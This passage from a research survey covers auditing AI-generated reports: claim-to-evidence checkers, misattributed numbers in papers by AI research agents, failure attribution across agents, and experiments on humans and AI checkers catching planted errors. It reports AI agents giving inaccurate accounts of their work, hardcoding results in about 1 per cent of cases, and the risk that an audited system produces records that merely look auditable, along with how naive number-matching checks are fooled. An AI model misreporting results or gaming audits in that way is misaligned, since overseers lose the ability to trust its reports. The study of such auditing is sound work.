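Some records will belong to the model's supplier, who may not want to share them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that suppliers publish a signed reference to each relevant entry with a few harmless details, so that a customer can verify that the entry exists and hasn't changed. It is unclear how often suppliers would agree. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing AI systems made of several connected parts. They found that access to information strongly influenced how people designed these audits. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

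### Linking each claim to its evidence

An audit trail is chronological, but a reader who doubts a sentence needs the evidence for that sentence. Qian and Ge propose storing a verification graph with each AI-generated report. The graph divides the report into small claims and links each one to specific evidence, such as a line in a results file. Each link is labelled to show whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, gives context or replaces older evidence. Other links show which claims depend on which. The graph also records provenance and the cost of each check.

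In one illustration, an AI agent reports that a new method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test and an older method 52.3, an improvement of 5.8. Both scores are accurate, but the comparison is invalid because the older method ran on a different version of the test. A suspicious reviewer might spend 40 minutes of computing time rerunning the new method and get 58.1 again, which would not reveal the error. A verification graph links the improvement to the two scores it depends on, and each score to its settings. A program could compare those settings in about three seconds.

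These timings are invented, and the paper is a research agenda rather than a finished tool. The main risk it describes is that the system under audit, which often produces both the graph and the report, may come to produce records that look easy to audit but are no more truthful. A link to a real file containing the reported number would reassure most reviewers, even if the number measured something else.

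### Real numbers from the wrong source

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues found in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) that misattribution was common in papers written by AI research agents. They studied 135 submissions from a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of fifteen recent scientific papers. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against a list of yes-or-no criteria, with access to the agent's code and results. Only 21 submissions passed all the integrity criteria.

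The judge's detailed verdicts suggest that such failures are more mundane than fabrication, the term commentators often use. The paper's description was judged not to match the code in 52 per cent of cases, and its numbers were judged untraceable in 38 per cent. Criteria aimed at overt cheating, such as typing results directly into the code, were violated in about 1 per cent. In one typical failure, a paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320.

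The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Another 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 did not appear in the files. Misattribution therefore accounted for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated the share at 81 per cent. They don't call the remaining six fabricated, because an agent may have calculated a number without saving it.

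One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but in the files that number was the standard deviation from a different run. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

The estimate rests on 53 numbers from one benchmark, labelled by two of the paper's authors. They worked without seeing the checker's verdicts, and they agreed on 94 per cent of the 48 numbers that both labelled separately. Even if the share is quite different in business reports, the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think most of these misattributions would disappear if agents inserted numbers directly from labelled results files instead of retyping them. That seems likely in simple cases, though they did not test it.

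The obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for each reported number, accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. The files contain so many values that almost any number matches one of them. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88 per cent of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

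Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at what each number describes. It follows fixed rules and uses no AI model.

1. It extracts from the paper every number with a decimal point, percentage sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It keeps the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It collects numbers and their labels from results files and logs. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
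3. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported number.
4. It scores how well the words around the reported number match the words attached to each entry.
5. It repeats the scoring with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.4583 the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

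The score in the fourth step is

shared words / √(distinct words in both texts together × words in the paper's text)

If the paper's text has six relevant words, the entry's label has four, and three appear in both, they contain seven distinct words between them. The score is 3 / √(7 × 6), or 0.46.

In one submission, the sentence containing 0.8749 mentioned half-chain entropy in bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a results file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another sentence gave 0.1000 as the result of an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker left it uncertified. The human labels agreed with the checker in both cases.

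The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and people could trace 78 of these, or 92 per cent. The researchers fixed the rules before labelling anything, and in submissions kept aside until the end, people could trace 27 of the 29 certified results. The word score provides most of the protection against misattribution, while the decoys mainly guard against invented numbers. With the decoys, the checker certified 1.3 per cent of deliberately altered values, down from 19 per cent without them.

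In exchange for this accuracy, the checker leaves most numbers undecided. It certified only about 23 per cent of the results in the papers, after correction for the sampling. People could trace 80 of the 126 labelled results that it did not certify. An organisation that treated "not verified" as "false" would have wrongly called those 80 numbers false while catching 46 unsupported ones. Many of the misses had ordinary causes, such as a sentence with several numbers, which dilutes the overlap in wording, or a log line that scored higher than the right entry.

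Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the evidence to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. It recognised 95 per cent of the traceable results but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods together accepted 52 of the results the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable. The researchers recommend that the checker certify what it can and the AI model sort the rest for human review.

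The researchers ran the checker on 99 submissions. It certified 76 and 63 per cent of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, and between 8 and 17 per cent from each of the other seven agents. The official judge had scored one of the seven, opus-5.5, almost as high as the second OpenAI agent, possibly because the judge checked only a few headline numbers per paper and opus-5.5 usually got those right. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis, but auditors who check the executive summary most carefully run a familiar risk of missing errors elsewhere.

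The figure of 21 passes in 135 also depends on the judge. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria, though in a different software set-up. It passed 12, including seven that the original judge had failed, and failed one of the six that the original had passed. Each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The study did not establish which judge was closer to a human expert, but both put the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order, so the ranking looks more trustworthy than the pass rate.

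### Finding the agent and the step

Errors are harder to trace when several agents pass work to each other. One may retrieve the data, another analyse it and a third write it up, so the agent that states a wrong figure often received it from an earlier one. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the agent and step responsible for an error.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a step as decisive if the run would have succeeded had someone corrected that step and let the work continue. Several steps can meet this test, and researchers disagree about which to blame. Suppose a drafting agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to catch it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, blame the earliest decisive error that remained uncorrected, which here is the invented fact. Chen and colleagues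 blame the checking agent, because the run could still have recovered until then. An organisation would probably want to repair both, but only one answer counts as correct in a benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-planning agent that recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. Later agents checked the budget repeatedly and even corrected an unrelated sum for food and activities, but the hotel total stayed wrong.

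The table gives the main 2026 scores. Most later work builds on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAVERSE, which covers long runs. The TRAVERSE scores in the table are for finding the first mistake.

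| Benchmark | Tested by | Exact step found | Responsible agent found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | Zheng and colleagues | 43–52% | 57–67% |
| Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | Zheng and colleagues | 25–39% | 57–82% |
| TraceElephant, complete records | Chen and colleagues | 30% | 66% |
| LongRCA Bench (156 steps on average) | Zhang and colleagues | 24% | 51% |
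| TRAVERSE, software tasks | Rahman and colleagues | 27% | not tested |
| TRAVERSE, computer-use tasks | Rahman and colleagues | 32% | not tested |

For TraceElephant and LongRCA Bench, the table gives the best score from several methods that only read the records, and for TRAVERSE, the best score from six general-purpose models. When Chen and colleagues also let the AI model rerun parts of the task to check possible answers, it found the step in 33 per cent of cases. The LongRCA result comes from a small, cheap model, and stronger models reached about 30 per cent on a subset of 200 runs. None of the scores in the table comes from GPT-6 Astra, so the newest systems may do better. The differences between models on the long Who&When runs mean little because the percentages seem to rest on only 28 runs, as all are multiples of 1/28.

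Finding the agent that caused an error looks much easier than finding the step, partly because the agent can sometimes be guessed from the type of task. On LongRCA Bench, always naming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would score 40 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the best method.

People also find the task hard. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently examined the same failed run, they chose the same step only 40 per cent of the time, and in 38 per cent of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. AI models therefore score low partly because which step was responsible can be a matter of opinion. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed considerably more on the narrower question of where a run first went wrong.

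High scores on error-tracing benchmarks can also be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks whose creators had planted some or all of the errors. In one set of runs, the agents' written reasoning happened to stop right after the planted error. A rule that simply picked the last step with any reasoning was correct in 99.7 per cent of cases, while GPT-4.1 scored 59 per cent. Models trained on these runs scored almost perfectly, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. A buyer of an error-tracing tool should therefore ask whether its advertised score comes from planted or natural errors.

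Training can still help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on naturally occurring failures labelled by people. It found first mistakes more accurately than much larger general models, including in a scientific field absent from its training. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, which is how many organisations learn of an error. It works back through the run and separates the step where the error began from those that passed it on or displayed it. It also allows for a step that should have happened but didn't. On Who&When, where it used information about the failed task instead of complaints, its accuracy was 37 per cent higher in relative terms than the best rival's on short runs and 14 per cent higher on long ones.

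### Tracing one wrong figure

In November, our hypothetical organisation sends a housing association a report stating that tenants waited an average of 4.5 days for a repair. The association's manager thinks this is far too low. Four agents produced the report: one fetched the repair records, one calculated statistics, one built a table and one wrote the text. An AI checker confirmed that every number appeared in the statistics file, and an employee signed the report.

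The auditor starts with the version the client received and works backwards. The edit history shows that the employee changed only the greeting. The writing agent received a table that already gave 4.5 days as the average, so it copied the error. The table agent received a statistics file with a mean of 11.2 days and a standard deviation of 4.5. The auditor recalculates the mean from the repair records and also gets 11.2, so the first two agents did not cause the error.

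An auditor could have got this far from the agents' outputs alone, but finding the reason requires the table agent's instructions. These were to use the last figure in each row, which was the mean until 12 October. The audit trail shows that a colleague then added the standard deviation to the end of each row for another client, and that the approval for this change covered only the calculation script.

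The dates fit, but they don't prove that the new layout caused the error. The auditor runs the table agent ten times with each layout, using the same model version. The agent reports 11.2 every time with the old layout and 4.5 with the new one.

By searching the trail, the organisation can identify the 310 reports that used the new layout, then check and correct them all. The record of the automatic check shows that nobody noticed the error because the checker looked for 4.5 in the file and found it. To prevent a repeat, the organisation should request the mean by name in the prompt and have the checker compare labels as well as values.

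A failure-attribution tool that read only this run would at best have named the table agent, which followed its instructions correctly. The cause was a change someone made weeks earlier, outside the run.

### When the log is complete but unhelpful

That example involved four agents and one obvious question, but Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, and that a log shows the order of events but not what caused them. Rahman and colleagues found that AI models became worse at locating the first mistake as runs grew longer. Keeping every record is therefore useful only if the organisation can search the records by document, prompt version and ideally individual number, because otherwise nobody will have time to find the evidence.

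Logs often include the reasoning a model wrote while it worked. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, like Qian and Ge, note that this reasoning can be as unreliable a guide to how the model reached its answer as an explanation it gives afterwards.

Zheng and colleagues found a related gap between the information inside models and what they write. When asked directly, one small open model, Qwen 7B, identified the faulty step in at most 14 per cent of short runs. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified it in 48 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model had information about the error that it did not express. That conclusion may overstate how much information the model had, since the classifier was trained on labelled examples and could have learned superficial cues. In Xu and Gao's tests, a similar classifier located 78 per cent of planted errors but only 31 per cent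 of natural ones.

Stated reasoning can still help an auditor decide where to look. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from one set of runs, the accuracy of three AI judges fell by more than 40 percentage points, although the errors were planted and often visible in the reasoning. An auditor can treat the reasoning as a lead and check it against tool results, saved files and a rerun. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' stricter checker does not use the agent's own notes.

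## Experiments on people who review AI output

An organisation can only trace an error that somebody has noticed. The earlier worked examples assumed that reviewers find 60 per cent of bad documents. To measure the catch rate, researchers plant known errors in AI output, ask people to review it, and count how many they find. In the three experiments below, people caught between 29 and 82 per cent of the planted errors, depending largely on the kind of error.

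PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues that resembles everyday office review. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians left two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

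In every faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem, so the low average did not come from one unusually hard case. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Checking a draft line by line misses omissions, so the physicians may have compared each draft with the reply they would have written. Omissions may be harder to find in longer documents. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, suggests they are particularly difficult to identify in those notes.

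*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) also measured false alarms. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them about the planted errors. Participants caught 44 per cent of the altered scores and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ones. At these rates, our hypothetical organisation's reviewers would flag 176 of the 400 bad documents and 960 good ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms.

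The experts scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, and seldom changed their own scores afterwards. They did so in 21 per cent of cases where the AI score was a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without revising their own rating. An expert who spots a wrong AI score has good reason to keep their own, so this is less worrying than it would be in an office where a reviewer has doubts about a draft but sends it anyway.

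Of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to an accountant's or analyst's work. The researchers asked 2,784 online crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. They had written the suggested figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

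| Planted error | Reviewers | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong digits in an emissions figure | Crowd workers | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | Crowd workers | 77% |
| Figure that doesn't meet the definition in the instructions | Crowd workers | 31% |
| Video score wrong by 4 points | Teaching experts | 55% |
| Video score wrong by 3 points | Teaching experts | 41% |
| Video score wrong by 2 points | Teaching experts | 29% |
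| Error in a reply to a patient | Physicians | 33% |

The experts caught larger errors more often, but they still let through 45 per cent of four-point errors, in which the AI system gave the lowest score on the five-point scale instead of the highest, or the reverse.

The crowd workers did fairly well at spotting misattribution, probably because the right table was on the same screen. An employee who first has to find the source might do much worse. The definitions were also on every screen, but the workers missed most of the errors that required applying them. For one table the AI figure was correct, but recognising this took some knowledge of how companies count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of the workers accepted it.

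### When experts receive wrong advice

In some experiments, reviewers make a professional judgement with an answer suggested by AI. In a well-known early example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. It was right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80 per cent of images when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

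These falls probably overstate the harm, because the baseline is performance with right advice, which presumably helped, rather than with no advice. A radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and then pick another wrong category. Neither point seems likely to explain a fall of 60 percentage points.

The effect also appears with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the group that received unaltered advice. Sánchez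 (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that the course did not prevent the effect, but not whether the course reduced it.

Reviewers can also make mistakes when an AI tool flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that reviewers who are given an AI checker may pay less attention to the documents it doesn't flag.

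Some of this behaviour has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Biro's physicians might likewise have missed many of the same errors in a colleague's draft. Their experiment measured how often they caught errors, but it had no comparison that could show how much of the failure was due to automation bias.

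### What changes the catch rate

Experience usually helps people review AI output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans. When shown scans on which the AI had marked a bulge that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23 per cent with them. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable either way. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more training was strongly protective.

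The advantage can be modest, though. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and crowd workers 76 per cent. The physicians in Biro's study missed most of the errors even though answering patients is part of their job.

The work an objection creates also affects how often reviewers object. Beck and colleagues asked half of their workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers objected less often, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. This is a problem for organisations that make reviewers fix whatever they flag. Letting reviewers pass doubtful figures to someone else would probably lead to more objections, including more mistaken ones.

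The evidence on time is weaker. The workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, and time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for workers' characteristics, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers caught more errors and raised more false alarms. But the workers chose their own pace, so this doesn't establish that giving reviewers more time would help. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judging AI answers relied more on fluency as the tasks grew denser, but the researchers changed the tasks and the scoring forms together, so the cause is hard to identify.

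In Beck's study, workers who were more sceptical of AI reviewed its output more accurately, mainly because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. This finding comes from about 1,200 workers who had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A manager could reasonably consider attitude when choosing reviewers, but the study did not test whether making people more sceptical would improve their work.

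Trust depends partly on how often people see the AI fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids fell by much less than the tool's record seemed to justify. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, a try would be worth about 20 cents less after five failures than after one.

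Anthis and colleagues measured people's willingness to use a tool, not their ability to catch its errors. If the same tendency affects review, a better tool would make its remaining errors harder to catch, because reviewers would have less reason to look for them. A result from Beck and colleagues doesn't fit this neatly. They made the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong, and it made no difference to how people handled the other seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. The results may differ because Anthis's participants learned whether each diagram was right, while Beck's workers had to work it out for themselves.

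Higher stakes and rewards did little to improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus, over a third of their basic pay for the task, for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but accuracy did not improve. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. Raising the stakes did not measurably change this, though it slightly reduced the extra confidence that people gained from the advice.

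### Tests of remedies

A common suggestion is for reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people stop and think before they can accept an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that these techniques reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Dong's experts scored every video before they saw the AI's scores, and they still missed more than half of the planted errors. No group saw the AI's scores first, so it is unclear whether scoring first helped the experts catch more errors.

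Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether clinicians do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first scored 82 per cent. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, so this three-point gap could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the analysis first did significantly better. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the analysis, and seeing good advice early can improve clinicians' scores without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

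In the same trial, clinicians who answered first then gave the AI system their answers along with the case. In 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, the system's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses, compared with 3 per cent when the AI answered first. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the reviewer's answer from the AI system until it has produced its own.

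Small differences in how reviewers are made to think can affect how many errors they miss. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways to make people think about AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People who considered the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered "what if" questions missed the most. The effect was small. Both techniques sound equally sensible in advance, so an organisation would have to test them on its own documents to find out which works.

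Explanations of AI output have helped reviewers in some experiments and misled them in others. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong advice, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether showing sources helps reviewers catch more errors. These results suggest that a link to the exact line behind a figure could help, because it makes the figure easier to check, but that a fluent paragraph about why the figure is right probably would not.

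Warnings about specific outputs look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians saw two cues. The first was the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and the second was an accuracy rating and traffic light for each case, which came from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so either could be responsible. The traffic light is in effect an AI checker, and if it wrongly shows green, it may reassure reviewers as missing prompts seem to have reassured the breast-screening readers.

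Adding a second human reviewer should help. If two people each caught 44 per cent of errors independently, together they would catch 69 per cent, while the false alarm rate would rise from 10 to 19 per cent. The actual gain in errors caught should be smaller, because reviewers often have the same blind spots. One of Dong's videos placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one admitted lacking the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake, so a reviewer with different knowledge may help more than another of the same kind.

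Many breast screening programmes already use two readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined what happened when an AI system did the first reading. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from the AI rather than from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent, because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women and the second readers' extra scepticism did not fully offset this.

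### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores, including those where the experts had no clear consensus or where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Real AI systems also make errors of those kinds, such as the one about DNA. Beck and colleagues reduced the problem by imitating mistakes that models had made. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI checkers, the best of which caught 71, but acknowledges that nobody knows how closely such errors resemble those in real papers.

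Human review was far more effective in a study cited in *For the record* than in Biro's. It cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. However, speech-recognition mistakes often produce odd words that stand out, while a language model's mistakes usually read well.

Researchers also plant far more errors than most organisations would tolerate. Errors affected 4 of the 18 drafts in Biro's experiment, 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's, and half of the cases given to the misled physicians in Pakistan. Sánchez makes this criticism of Dratsch's study and adds that the readings had no consequences for patients. Frequent errors probably keep reviewers alert, so people would catch a smaller share at work, where perhaps one document in 25 is bad. The lack of consequences could have the opposite effect, since participants may not try as hard as they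 would for a real patient.

Knowing that researchers are watching could make people more careful, especially after a warning that the AI may be wrong. But many experiments use people with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies of automation bias, nine of which found it. Five of those nine recruited crowd workers for tasks they had no stake in and no knowledge of. The four studies that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. Figures from crowd workers may therefore not apply to professionals, although the physicians in Biro's study did badly on a realistic task.

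An organisation can avoid several of these problems by planting errors in its own routine work, copied from mistakes it has found before. Its reviewers would face their usual workload and would not know which documents were tests. If they caught 44 of 100 planted errors, the organisation would know its catch rate for such errors to within about ten points, and could use it in the formula that corrects an error rate for missed errors. It would have to log every planted error and, before the documents went out, remove any that the reviewers missed. Planting errors might also make reviewers more alert, though this seems to be untested. Anthis's results suggest it, since people who saw more failures relied on the tool less, but the same wariness could lead reviewers to reject more good documents.

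## Experiments on AI systems that check AI output

People take about 5,000 hours to read 10,000 documents. An AI checker could read them for $500 to $3,000, based on the prices in two of the experiments below (roughly 5 and 30 cents a document). Researchers test these checkers the way they test people, by planting errors in documents, mostly scientific papers.

### Catch rates on planted errors

In Litvak's test on ten psychology papers, eleven AI systems each caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 planted errors, and together they caught 93. Checking their combined output would mean reading about 3,600 comments, or some 360 per paper, though many are presumably duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong. Systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, so the ranking may partly reflect how many comments each system made.

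Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which tested papers from eight fields. Their best system caught 72 per cent of planted errors, and six models together caught 83 per cent. They also put one system online, where its comments received 1.44 likes for every dislike. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested twelve systems, including their own, SKEPTHICAL. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61 per cent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 per cent. A prompt with a long list of specific checks raised Claude's rate to 53 per cent and Gemini's to 37 per cent, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. A catch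 rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and an organisation that changes either has to measure it again.

The lowest scores come from older or smaller models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models on 145 planted errors. The models caught 12 per cent of the errors, or 22 per cent when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers and figures. Half of the reviews they wrote from the text alone described figures they had not been given.

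| Test | Planted errors | Catch rates of single systems | Wrong flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Litvak | 100, psychology | 30–71% | not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | eight fields | up to 72% | not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177, astrophysics | 1–71% | 1–9% of flags for most systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180, machine learning | 2–81% | 4–23% of flags for most systems |
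| Alharbi | 145, machine learning | 12% on average, 22% with a prompt to verify | not measured |

The best of these systems have catch rates in the same range as those of people in planted-error experiments, who caught between 29 and 82 per cent of the errors, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so current catch rates are probably higher.

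The last column shows the share of each system's flags on unaltered papers that Zubeldia and colleagues counted as clearly wrong. This share can differ greatly from the system's false alarm rate. SKEPTHICAL raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and 3 were clearly wrong. That is 3 per cent of flags, but if each was on a different paper, one paper in five had a clearly wrong flag. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30 per cent of these flags were wrong in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

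Citation errors were the hardest to catch in the astrophysics papers. SKEPTHICAL, which has to fetch each cited paper before judging a claim about it, caught 47 per cent of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27 per cent. One of the others, the coding agent Claude Code, could have fetched the same papers but never did. SKEPTHICAL had no such lead in machine learning, probably because that literature was already in the models' training data. An organisation's client files are not, so a system that checks business documents should be required to open the file every time.

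### Omissions

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure they took. A careful reviewer would ask about both.

Fox and colleagues studied this weakness in clinical notes that AI software drafts from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note omitted a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it added or altered one. They then asked AI judges to compare each note with the transcript, using eight designs that varied the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of times they asked.

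The judges gave the flawed note a worse score than its correct twin in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. For omissions the figure was 50 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The results were worse when there was no correct twin to compare with, as in real use. The best design that gave a score flagged 8 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of correct notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two designs that answered yes or no flagged over 40 per cent of notes with omissions, but also 32 per cent of correct ones.

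Fox and colleagues tried five remedies:

- telling the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy
- asking for a score instead of a yes or no
- asking eight times and combining the answers
- rewording the prompt
- letting a program rewrite the prompt repeatedly and keep the versions that scored best

Most of these changes affected how often the judge flagged notes without making it much better at telling good notes from bad. The exception was an added instruction to report omissions, which doubled the catch rate from 13 to 26 per cent without increasing false alarms. The judge still flagged 12 per cent of correct notes.

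The researchers' explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look at. It helped to start from the source, as human reviewers have to. The checker first lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note.

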